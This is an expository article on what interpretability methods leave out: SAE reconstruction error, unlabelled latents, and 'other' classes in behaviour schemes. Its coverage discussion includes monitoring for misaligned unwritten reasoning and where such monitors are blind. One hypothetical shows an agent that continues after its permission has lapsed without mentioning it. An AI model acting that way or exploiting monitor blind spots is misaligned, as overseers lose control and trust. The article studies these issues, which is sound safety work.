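# Residual categories in interpretability: what "other", "uninterpretable" and reconstruction error leave out

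## What a residual category is and when it can be ignored

A residual category holds whatever does not fit the other categories in a classification scheme. Some schemes name it "other", "none of the above" or "not elsewhere classified". Others have no explicit residual category, and the leftover cases go uncounted. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks such as language models, has both kinds. Researchers split a model's internal activity into components, label the components, sort them into classes and draw a conclusion about the model. Each step leaves something out, and whether that matters depends partly on what was left out and partly on the conclusion.

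Most of the work discussed here belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a trained network. As the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the method, researchers propose internal variables, derive predictions from them and test the predictions by intervening on the network. Until recently, some leading teams hoped for a complete account. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to fully understand a model's mechanisms, but has turned over the past year toward research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a similar turn in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Incomplete accounts are now normal, partly by necessity and partly by choice.

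### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for the token, called an activation, which is often thousands of numbers long. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers read from and add to a running vector called the residual stream, a term unrelated to residual categories.

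A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. Most features do not correspond to a single neuron, which is one number in the activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a small one-layer model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

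The standard explanation is superposition. On this view, features are directions in activation space, and the network packs in more of them than the space has dimensions. They cannot all be at right angles, so reading off one feature also picks up a little of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call this interference in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Their smallest example stores two features in a single number *h*. Feature A adds 1 to *h* and feature B subtracts 1, and each is present independently with probability *p*. A decoder that reads a positive *h* as A and a negative *h* as B is wrong only when both are present and cancel, which has probability *p*². The decoder explains a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when *p* is 1%, so the packing causes little error as long as features are rare. A linear decoder of *h* explains at most 50%,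 however rare the features are.

### Sparse autoencoders, labels and probes

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a long list, one can try to learn the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with two steps. The encoder turns an activation **x** into a long vector of non-negative numbers, and the decoder turns these back into an approximation of **x**. In the version that Bricken and colleagues trained:

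*f*ᵢ(**x**) = ReLU( *W*ₑ(**x** − **b**_d) + **b**ₑ )ᵢ

**x̂** = **b**_d + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here *W*ₑ is a learned matrix, the **b**s are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each index *i* labels a latent, one entry in the learned dictionary, with its own direction **d**ᵢ of length 1. Training minimises the squared distance between **x** and **x̂** plus a penalty *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**). The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and L0 is the average number that stay active. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons to learn dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

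The error vector is **x** − **x̂**. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared length of this vector divided by the variance of the activations.

The training loss determines much of what ends up in the error vector. Suppose a single feature is present with strength *v*. A latent that outputs *a* incurs a loss of (*v* − *a*)² + *λa*, which is lowest at *a* = *v* − *λ*/2. A feature weaker than *λ*/2 therefore gets no output, however common it is, and a stronger feature leaves an error of length *λ*/2 even if it has a perfect latent of its own. Rare features are also likely to be left out. Missing a feature that occurs on a share *p* of tokens adds roughly *p·v*² to the average squared error, so when the number of latents is limited, using one for a feature that occurs once in a million tokens does little to reduce the loss.

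Latents don't come with names, so in automated interpretation a language model supplies them. Bricken and colleagues showed Anthropic's model Claude examples of the tokens on which a latent fires and had it write an explanation. Claude then used only that explanation to predict the latent's activity on new text, making 540 predictions per latent. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and true activity.

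A probe, by contrast, starts with a label. Someone chooses a property, collects examples labelled for it and trains a small classifier to predict the property from activations. A probe can therefore find only what somebody thought to look for. A low score is also hard to interpret. In the example of two features in one number, a linear probe for feature A would score poorly even though the number encodes A almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear-probe score need not mean a feature is absent.

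### "Not elsewhere classified"

Questionnaires, censuses and disease registers used residual categories long before research on neural networks did. Susan Leigh Star and Geoffrey Bowker, two scholars of information systems, made these categories a subject of study. *Enacting silence* (Star and Bowker, 2007) defines them as those "which cannot be formally represented within a given classification system". *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) lists the usual formal ones, including "not stated", "don't know", "response unidentifiable", "incoherent" and "none of the above". Star observes that people mostly treat such a category as a convenience, like a kitchen junk drawer, that lets them get on with their main problem. She wants researchers to examine what these categories contain.

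Things end up in a residual category for different reasons. One is rarity. The occupational classification of Australia and New Zealand had 77 "not elsewhere classified" codes when Star wrote, and its rule for putting an occupation there was a "lack of numerical significance". Under that rule, she points out, "Prime Minister" becomes a residual occupation, and a register of diseases that followed it would lose the occasional case of bubonic plague. Another reason is that nobody yet has the right concept. In the early years of AIDS, when doctors associated the disease with gay men, patients who had caught it from a blood transfusion fitted no category for several years. The fault can also lie in the recording. An answer coded "incoherent" may come from a respondent who has dementia, speaks another language or is sick of surveys, and these cases can't be told apart from the code. In 1910 an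 international commission on causes of death gave a similar mix of reasons for its "undefined diseases": there was too little information, medicine had characterised the disease badly, or the doctor had not completed the diagnosis. Residual categories also include people who refuse to answer, out of fear or shame, and things that the designer of the form considered irrelevant.

Rarity applies to features most directly, since an average over tokens gives a rare feature little weight even if it is important. Lacking a concept for something also applies. One of Bricken and colleagues' latents fired on some strings in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, with no apparent rule. They eventually noticed that these strings decode to ordinary text. Until then, a fair-minded annotator would have had to call the latent uninterpretable, though nothing was wrong with it. Latents can go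 unlabelled for almost the same reasons as those on the commission's list: there are too few examples, human vocabulary describes the property badly, or the labeller stopped too early.

Fear and shame do not carry over to activations, which have no motive for declining to answer. There may be a partial analogue in behaviour. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A scheme that classifies written reasoning will miss whatever reasoning the model does not write out, whatever the cause.

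Star also insists that things are residual only relative to some set of questions. This seems right for models, since a latent that belongs under "other" in a study of grammar may be the main finding in a study of deception.

### Where things drop out of an interpretability study

Mortality statisticians found that a large "other" category looked bad, so they spread vague entries across the whole list of diseases. Jacques Bertillon estimated that over half the causes of death in Paris in 1900 would have been classed as "other" if the residual entries had been combined. The leftovers in an interpretability study are also spread out, though not on purpose. They arise at four points, and each is a share of a different total.

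| What drops out | The whole it is part of | What the study usually records |
|---|---|---|
| Variance the SAE does not reconstruct | Variance of the activations at one layer | The FVU |
| Features without a latent (missing features) | All features the model represents, a number nobody knows | Nothing |
| Latents without a usable label or class | Latents in the dictionary | A count, sometimes after a filter |
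| Behaviours outside the scheme | Behaviours in the transcripts studied | The size of "other", if the scheme has one |

To see how these differ, suppose a model that does office work represents, on certain tokens, that a permission it relies on has lapsed.

Perhaps the SAE has a latent for exactly this concept, but the signal is faint and the latent recovers half of it. The other half goes into the error vector, even though the concept is in the dictionary.

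The dictionary might instead have no latent for lapsed permission, but have one for permissions and one for past dates. When both are active, the sum of their directions is close to the missing direction, so the error vector may be quite short even though the feature is missing. Missing features and reconstruction error therefore overlap but are not the same. A dictionary can reconstruct activations well while lacking some features, and even a perfect dictionary would leave some error because of the sparsity penalty.

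With a larger dictionary, the concept may get its own latent but a poor label. Given a few emails, the labelling model outputs "formal correspondence". This label predicts the latent's activity badly, so the latent counts as uninterpretable, or a researcher who sorts latents into syntax, topics and named entities puts it under "other". The latent may also be excluded before it is labelled. Of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues analysed most closely, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and 292 more fired on fewer than one in a million and had other unusual properties. They excluded both groups from further analysis. This is reasonable because these latents mostly look broken, but it would also exclude a latent for a very rare concept.

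Finally, a study may classify the model's behavior rather than its activations. For example, a scheme for labeling transcripts might have classes for planning, checking, asking the user and calling a tool. In one transcript, the model detects that its permission has lapsed and continues without mentioning it. An annotator can label this "other" if the scheme has that class. Otherwise, the annotator will probably label it as calling a tool, and the labels won't show that the behavior fit none of the classes.

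Coverage is the share of some whole that a taxonomy accounts for, so a coverage figure means little unless you know what the whole is. If an SAE reconstructs 90% of the variance and 80% of its latents have usable labels, the two figures can't be multiplied to conclude that 72% has been explained, because the first is a share of variance and the second is a share of latents.

### How much coverage a conclusion needs

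Showing that a model *has* some feature takes very little coverage. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Nothing in the error vector could overturn this. Shi and colleagues separate such claims into six levels of strength, from showing that some decoder can read a feature to giving an account that predicts new counterfactuals. But a stronger claim about one feature mostly needs better experiments on that feature, and surveying more of the others adds little. The exception is a claim that implies no other latent is involved. The Arabic latent does not fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different latent does, so it would be wrong to say that the model tracks Arabic script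 *only* through the first latent.

To claim that some *share* of features is of a given kind, a study needs to know the size of the remainder. If it leaves out a share *r* of the latents and finds that a share *s* of the rest are of that kind, the share among all latents lies between (1 − *r*)*s* and (1 − *r*)*s* + *r*. The 460 latents that Bricken and colleagues set aside make *r* about 11%. If they had found 70% of the rest interpretable, the figure for the whole dictionary would lie between 62% and 73%, which is a tolerable range. But these bounds apply to latents, and people usually want to know about features, for which *r* is unknown. The share also depends on the dictionary's size. One of 512 latents was specific to base64 in the smallest dictionary and three of 4,096 in the next, so the share fell by more than half although the model was the same.

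A claim that the model has *no* such feature requires an analysis that covers nearly all of the model. Star distinguishes between information systems that survey and those that monitor. A survey collects aggregates and can be useful even if a few per cent of its entries are "other". A monitoring network exists to catch a single important event, such as an earthquake or a nuclear test, and one dismissed squiggle may be that event. Much safety work is monitoring, including the search for misaligned thoughts that a model does not write down, which Lindsey names among the Anthropic team's priorities. An alarm from such a monitor supports a claim that something is there, and it can be right even if the monitor covers only a fraction of the model. Anyone who is reassured by the lack of an alarm is claiming that nothing is there. The teams that gave up on a complete account therefore still face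 the problem of coverage, at least where they rely on the lack of an alarm.

### The argument for ignoring the remainder

Researchers routinely set the remainder aside. The argument for doing so has four premises, though people seldom write it out in full.

1. The remainder is small.
2. It has no structure: it is noise, with no features in it.
3. The model does not use it.
4. Whatever the researcher is looking for is no likelier to lie in the remainder than elsewhere.

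If all four hold, what is true of the classified part is true of the model, near enough.

If the remainder is pure noise, its size hardly matters, because it contains nothing to find. If the model doesn't use the remainder, it can be large and structured without undermining a claim about what drives the model's behaviour. If the remainder has some structure and the model makes some use of it, then its size matters, and so does whether it contains what one is looking for. One should probably plan for this last case.

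Whether a remainder is small also depends on how it is measured. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction from their main dictionary, the model kept 79% of the layer's benefit to its predictions. With their largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. They warn against taking such figures at face value because they expect a long tail, in which each further gain takes more and more features. A remainder that adds little to prediction loss could therefore still contain a very large number of features.

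The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook, and a little arithmetic shows how much a claim of absence depends on it. Let π be the probability, before any search, that the model has the feature in question, and let *q* be the probability that the feature, if it exists, lies in the remainder. Suppose that a search of the classified part would certainly find it there, and that the search finds nothing. The probability that the model has the feature anyway is

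π*q* / (π*q* + 1 − π).

When the starting probability is 50% and the remainder holds 5% of the features, the effect of an empty search depends on *q*. If the feature is no more likely to be in the remainder than any other feature, *q* is 5%, and the empty search lowers the probability to about 5%. If the feature is the kind that tends to end up in remainders, because it is rare, faint or hard to put into words, *q* might be 60%, and the probability falls only to about 38%.

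All four premises are empirical, and experiments on real models provide evidence about each one. The error vector is the natural place to begin because it is the only remainder that researchers can measure exactly.

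## The size and make-up of reconstruction error

Papers on SAEs usually summarize the error vector by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) or its complement, the variance explained. A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and an SAE that always output the mean would have an FVU of 1. How strongly an FVU of 0.01 supports the first premise, that the remainder is small, depends on which directions carry the variance.

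The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared components along any complete set of perpendicular directions. The FVU is therefore a weighted average, Σᵢ *w*ᵢ FVUᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is the share of the variance that lies along direction *i* and FVUᵢ is the fraction of that variance the SAE misses. If a direction carries a thousandth of the variance, missing it completely adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the FVU. This matters because directions can carry very different amounts of variance, and in many language models nearly all of it lies along one direction.

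### One direction with most of the variance

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on ten openly available language models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B. They mostly used the TopK design, which keeps the *k* largest latents on each token (here, 64) and sets the rest to zero. L0 therefore equals *k*, and the loss needs no sparsity penalty. They then measured the share of variance in a middle layer that lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction with the most variance. This share ranged from about 70% to 99.9%.

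The first principal component (PC1) is so large because of massive activations, a known quirk of transformers. On a few tokens, often including the first one in a text, a few entries of the activation are enormous. Early layers write these values largely regardless of the text's content, and later layers attend heavily to those tokens. A handful of these huge vectors pointing in the same direction is enough to make PC1 explain far more variance than the other components.

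Delisle and Tan call the variance outside PC1 content variance. To see what the dominant direction does to the score, split the error vector into a part **e**₁ along PC1 and a part **e**_c perpendicular to it. The squared lengths add. Write E for the average over tokens, *V* for the total variance, *V*₁ for the variance along PC1 and *V*_c for the content variance, so that *V* = *V*₁ + *V*_c. Then

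FVU_total = E‖**e**₁‖²/*V* + E‖**e**_c‖²/*V* = (*V*₁/*V*)(E‖**e**₁‖²/*V*₁) + (*V*_c/*V*)(E‖**e**_c‖²/*V*_c).

With *w*₁ = *V*₁/*V*, this is

FVU_total = *w*₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − *w*₁) FVU_content.

The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and the reported score is close to (1 − *w*₁) FVU_content. In Qwen-2.5-7B, *w*₁ is 99.888%, which leaves 0.112% of the variance for content, and the SAE fails to reconstruct 33.0% of that. The total FVU is then 0.00112 × 0.33 ≈ 0.00037, about 890 times smaller than the FVU on content, and a paper could truthfully report that the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance.

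| Model | Share of variance along PC1 | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% |

The Qwen SAE has the lowest total FVU in the table and the Gemma-2-9B SAE has the highest, but outside PC1 the Qwen SAE has the highest FVU. Comparisons of total FVU between models are therefore close to meaningless unless they first account for PC1.

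The figures in the last column depend on the dictionaries as well as the models. These dictionaries are small, with four times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and were trained on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. In GPT-2, doubling the number of latents lowered the content FVU from about 15% to 13%, and doubling the number active on each token lowered it to 11%. The remainder is still hard to call small, though it is much lower than for a simple baseline of 64 ordinary principal components, which leaves between 34% and 74% of the content variance unexplained.

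#### Unstable latents

The dominant direction also distorts judgements about which latents matter. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much setting each one to zero raises the model's prediction loss. They then trained a second SAE from a different random start and counted two latents as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. One would expect the top-ranked latents to match more often, since latents that the model relies on heavily should be easier to identify consistently.

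A small example explains most of this. Suppose the activation is *a***v**, where **v** is the PC1 direction, and two latents have directions cos *θ* **v** + sin *θ* **u** and cos *θ* **v** − sin *θ* **u**, where **u** is any direction perpendicular to **v** and *θ* is any angle. If both are active at *a*/(2 cos *θ*), the **u** parts cancel and the sum is exactly *a***v**. Every choice of **u** and *θ* works equally well, so there is no reason for two training runs to learn the same pair. If one latent is removed, the **u** parts no longer cancel, and the squared error is *a*²/(4 cos² *θ*). At 80 degrees this is 8.3*a*², whereas removing both latents leaves an error of only *a*². Latents like these rank at the top because removing one of them breaks a cancellation, so their rank is little evidence of what they represent.

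Two results support this account. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent that lies outside PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact, they reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in four models. A penalty on the size of the latents' activities should discourage such pairs, because a pair needs a total activity of *a*/cos *θ* where a single latent along **v** needs *a*. Adding this penalty to a GPT-2 SAE raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. SAEs trained with the older ReLU-and-penalty loss that Bricken and colleagues used don't have the problem.

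#### The correction and its limits

Delisle and Tan's correction is to subtract the PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the output. In the models with the problem, the share of top-50 latents that recur across runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Content error also fell, by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the standard SAE's 64 active latents had helped rebuild PC1, leaving almost none for anything else. For an existing SAE, one can instead drop latents with noticeable PC1 alignment from the ranking, which removes 0.7–4% of latents. In a test that edited five highly ranked latents to flip a verb between singular and plural, dropping them raised the success rate in Pythia-1.4B from 0% to 32%.

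The problem is far from universal. The two Gemma models show no such instability, and in the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 carries only 11% of the variance. Leaving out the first token of each text cuts the PC1 share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it remains at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Many public SAEs also avoid the problem, often because their makers rescale activations before training. In two large collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, the content FVU is only 1.02 to 1.05 times the total. More importantly, the correction does not eliminate the remainder. Outside Qwen, it lowered the content error by only 0.8% to 4.9% of its value.

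Massive activations can also make an SAE look worse than it is. The SAEs used in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reconstruct these activations badly, and in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one in a thousand tokens account for essentially all the squared error. For the other models in that study, leaving such tokens out changes the explained variance by less than 0.03. So a single FVU can greatly understate or overstate the error on ordinary tokens, depending on how well the SAE reconstructs the few tokens with massive activations.

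### The constant in the scaling law

A natural response to a large remainder is to train a larger dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this at OpenAI with up to 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. They found that the error *L* depends on the number of latents *n* and the number active *k* as

*L*(*n*, *k*) = exp(*α* + *β*_k ln *k* + *β*_n ln *n* + *γ* ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(*ζ* + *η* ln *k*).

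Only the first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, because the second doesn't contain *n*. With the fitted values, *ζ* = −1.32 and *η* = −0.085, the second term is about 0.20 when 32 latents are active. The total error is then about 0.47 for a dictionary of 33,000 latents and about 0.30 for one of 16 million. At 16 million, the second term makes up two thirds of the error, and halving the other third would take about 70 times as many latents. Allowing more active latents reduces the second term only slowly, to about 0.18 with 128 active.

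This constant is not another effect of PC1. Gao and colleagues centred each activation and scaled it to length 1 before training, so a few huge vectors could not dominate the score. Delisle and Tan checked OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, which use the same preparation, and found that the content FVU was only 1.03 times the total FVU on the rescaled activations.

Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, in the extreme case unstructured noise, which would be very hard to model with a few latents. They also noted that an SAE with infinitely many latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having one pointing in every direction, though such an SAE would be useless. The constant therefore describes a trend over the range of sizes anyone has trained. That trend would have to break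 at some enormous size, so the error is not literally "irreducible".

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) started from the constant and studied the error vector itself in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They call the unexplained variance "dark matter". Shi and colleagues warn that other authors use the term for different quantities, and that the published percentages are not interchangeable.

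Engels and colleagues used 329 public SAEs from Gemma Scope (for Gemma 2 2B and 9B) and Llama Scope (for Llama 3.1 8B). They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, and dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because early tokens are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of them and scored it on the rest. The problem with PC1 probably has little effect on the results, because the first tokens are gone and these SAEs have content errors close to their total errors.

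#### Two regressions

The first regression predicts the squared length of the error vector on each token from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Across all combinations of model, layer, width and L0, it explained between 70% and 95% of the variance. The share explained is low in the first few layers, mostly between 80% and 95% in the middle layers, and drops steeply at the end. Except in the earliest layers, the full activation predicts the error much better than the identity of the token, the length of the activation, the number of active latents or the model's loss.

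Missing features would produce this pattern. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present with a fixed strength *s*ᵢ along its own direction **y**ᵢ. The error's squared length on any token is then the sum of *s*ᵢ² over the features present. A probe with the direction Σ *s*ᵢ**y**ᵢ gets a contribution of *s*ᵢ² from each of these features, so it predicts the squared length perfectly. If the features overlap or vary in strength, the prediction is worse but can still be good.

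The second, more demanding regression predicts the whole error vector with a linear map from the activation, and it explained between 15% and 72% of the variance. This figure falls as the dictionary gets larger or more latents are active. Engels and colleagues found that the predicted error had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation. The similarity would be close to 1 if the map were only correcting for SAE reconstructions being too short (those in Gemma Scope are about 10% shorter than the activations).

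Linear error is the part of the error that the map predicts, and nonlinear error is the rest. As a share of the activations' variance, nonlinear error is roughly the FVU times the fraction of the error that the map leaves unexplained. If a small SAE has an FVU of 30% and the map explains half its error, the nonlinear part is 15%. If a wider SAE has an FVU of 25% but the map explains only 40% of its error, the nonlinear part is still 15%. Real SAEs behave much like this in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. At a fixed L0, their nonlinear error stays about constant over several multiples of dictionary size while linear error shrinks. The same pattern appears token by token, and larger SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. In the other layers, nonlinear error falls somewhat with width, although there are too few SAEs to be sure.

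#### How the two parts differ

Engels and colleagues took one SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, whose error is about half linear and half nonlinear, and trained a new SAE on each part to see what it contains. The SAE trained on linear error had an FVU of about 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the one trained on nonlinear error. In automated interpretation of 1,000 latents from each, those from the linear part scored about five percentage points higher. The first regression also works less well on nonlinear error, which suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer missing features.

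These differences are all in the same direction, but they are not large. It would be difficult to tell from the two FVUs alone that one half consists of features and the other of something else.

Adding either part of the error back into the reconstruction recovers lost prediction performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. Nonlinear error therefore affects prediction too, and can't be set aside as harmless.

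They tried two ways of reducing nonlinear error. First, they kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower search that builds up a good combination of dictionary features for each activation. This lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left nonlinear error almost unchanged. Second, they tried to predict the error from SAEs on the layer's inputs: the preceding residual stream and the layer's attention and feedforward outputs. Each of these predicted between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. The SAE's own reconstruction predicted 50%, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the definition of nonlinear error includes the reconstruction.

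#### What linear prediction can show

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three parts: features the dictionary lacks, a dense component that no short list of directions can capture, and errors that the SAE introduces on the features it does have. They suggest that linear error is mostly the first two and nonlinear error mostly the third. To check this, they built artificial activations from an SAE's own latents and added known amounts of random noise at different points. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for the dense component and 0.90 for the introduced error. But the method failed when they built the activations from random directions instead. Even without noise, it gave a curve where theory predicted a straight line. The decomposition therefore depends on real features being arranged like SAE latents, which is part of what researchers want to find out.

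Linear predictability shows that the SAE neglects certain directions, but does not by itself show that they contain features. If 100 of the 3,584 dimensions in Gemma 2 9B held pure noise and the SAE ignored them, a linear map that copied those 100 dimensions would predict the error perfectly. SAEs trained on the error are better evidence for the second premise.

### Dictionaries trained on the error

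Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, left a general-purpose SAE unchanged and trained a second, small SAE to predict the first one's error on one kind of text. The second SAE had 1,024 latents, about five of them active at a time. At layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B, adding it raised the explained variance from 57% to 72% on chemistry texts, from 46% to 73% on Russian texts, and from 69% to 77% on United Nations debates. It therefore removed about a third of the error on chemistry, half on Russian and a quarter on the debates. On general text, adding it changed the scores by less than 1%.

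Most of the extra latents don't duplicate old ones, since they have low cosine similarity to anything in the first dictionary. This directly refutes the second premise, at least in its strict form. Much of the remainder on Russian text consisted of regularities rather than noise. An SAE could learn them easily once it saw enough Russian, but the first SAE had trained on educational web pages, mostly in English.

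Training on the error does not seem to be essential. On the United Nations debates, Koriagin and colleagues got the same explained variance by adding 1,024 randomly initialised latents to the original SAE and training only those on the new texts, though slightly more latents were active. The improvement came from extra capacity and relevant data. An SAE can have a low average error on general text and still leave a large, learnable error in a narrow area, so someone who studies such an area would do well to measure the FVU there.

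*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeats the process through boosting, in which each SAE trains on what the previous ones left over, and reports better reconstruction. It also proves that adding the reconstructions of several SAEs is equivalent to joining their dictionaries into one. Each round therefore adds active latents as well as new directions, so the improvement is compatible with a constant error at a fixed L0. Boosting shows that the errors contain learnable structure, but not that the constant in the scaling law would disappear.

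### Why some error persists

If rare missing features were the only source of error, the error would keep shrinking, however slowly, as the dictionary grows. Part of it appears not to shrink, and researchers have proposed noise, weak encoders, dense subspaces and curved features as other explanations.

#### Noise

A model's activations are a fixed function of its input, so noise here means variation with no pattern that a few latents could exploit. Noise is the simplest explanation and fits the flat trend, but it fits less well with a result from Engels and colleagues. They trained an SAE on nonlinear error that recovered 41% of the variance, and its latents were nearly as interpretable as those for linear error. This isn't decisive, because any SAE also recovers some of the variance of pure noise. Noise may be part of the remainder, but nobody has isolated it in a trained model.

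#### Weak encoders

An SAE's encoder has to choose the active latents in a single step, although finding the best sparse combination is a hard optimisation problem. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) explain in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that this goes wrong when many latents point in similar directions, because a tiny change in the activation can then completely change which combination is best, and a one-step encoder cannot follow such abrupt changes. In their artificial data with strongly overlapping features, TopK training left more than 95% of the latents permanently inactive at typical sparsity levels.

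Gradient pursuit tests this explanation on a real model, and it barely reduced nonlinear error, which is evidence against a weak encoder as the main cause. But the test kept a dictionary trained with the weak encoder, and training with a better encoder might have produced different directions. Chaudhry and colleagues focus mainly on inactive latents, and their remedy achieves competitive reconstruction, which falls short of removing a constant.

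#### Dense subspaces

Part of the activation may not be sparse. If a component has independent, normally distributed values along 1,000 directions, keeping the 60 largest on each token captures only about a third of its variance and leaves no active latents for anything else. Adding more directions of the same kind would not help much. Engels (2025) leans towards this view in his master's thesis, *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*. Since SAEs of different sizes do badly on the same tokens, he suggests that they may systematically miss certain subspaces, which he hypothesises contain inherently dense features.

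The original paper has some evidence for a dense component. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated the total error to very large dictionaries, it levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain, as one would expect if the component exists. This result relies on extending two fitted curves well beyond the data. Shi and colleagues describe the dense component as a proposed explanation, since nobody has identified it in a trained model.

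A more direct test is to give the SAE a separate channel for dense directions, which Engels and colleagues suggest as a future design. Delisle and Tan's correction is such a channel with only one direction. It removed a third of the content error in Qwen-2.5-7B but very little in the other models. If dense subspaces explain the persistent error in the other models, those subspaces must have more than one dimension.

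#### Curved features

Some concepts take up more than one direction. Models represent the days of the week, for example, as points around a circle. Researchers call such a curved set of points a feature manifold. A circle lies in a plane, so an SAE can reconstruct it exactly with four latents, one for each direction along the plane's two axes. At most two of these are active at a time, but sparse training favours even fewer. An SAE can also tile the circle with latents spaced evenly around it and activate only one at a time. Eight such latents leave 5% of the circle's variance unexplained, and sixteen leave 1.3%. For a surface with *D* dimensions, the error of a tiling with *n* latents falls roughly as *n*^(−2/*D*), so if *D* is 10, doubling the number of latents lowers the error by only 13%.

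Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out how tiling affects the rest of the dictionary. They assume that the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i*^−(1+*α*), and that the error on one feature falls as *m*^−*β* when *m* latents tile it. If *β* is larger than *α*, the number of features that get a latent grows in proportion to *N*, the total number of latents. If *β* is smaller, it grows only as *N*^((1+*β*)/(1+*α*)). With *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large has latents for about five times as many features. In one simulation, so many latents tiled a single common manifold that an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features.

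Reconstruction error would then be a poor guide to missing features, because it keeps falling while most new latents go to features the SAE already has. This doesn't explain a constant, however, since the error in the model still falls as a power law. Michaud and colleagues also leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points also varied in their distance from the centre, tiling stopped early, and real features may well vary in the same way.

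The most relevant study of the constant itself is *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026). They fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they also estimated the activations' intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which they can vary locally), their curvature, and two related measures. These measures predicted how quickly error falls as dictionary size grows, including in layers held out of the fit, and were better predictors than the layer's depth in the network.

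They then trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds whose dimension and curvature they could vary separately. Intrinsic dimension controlled how fast the error fell as the SAEs grew, while curvature controlled how much error was left at the largest size they trained. A flat piece fits a curved surface only approximately, and the gap depends on how strongly the surface bends. At the six layers of the Gemma models with enough SAE sizes to estimate a constant, the constants followed the order this account predicts.

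Of the four explanations, curved features now have the most support, mainly because Zaher and colleagues varied curvature on its own and saw the remaining error change. Their evidence from language models is weaker. Most layers have only two dictionary sizes in common, which is too few to estimate a constant, and six layers are few for a correlation. They also measured the activations as a whole, and a layer with a large dense component would have a high intrinsic dimension too, so the results for real models do not clearly distinguish dense subspaces from curved features. Both could contribute, and a feature with many dimensions that is present on most tokens would count as either.

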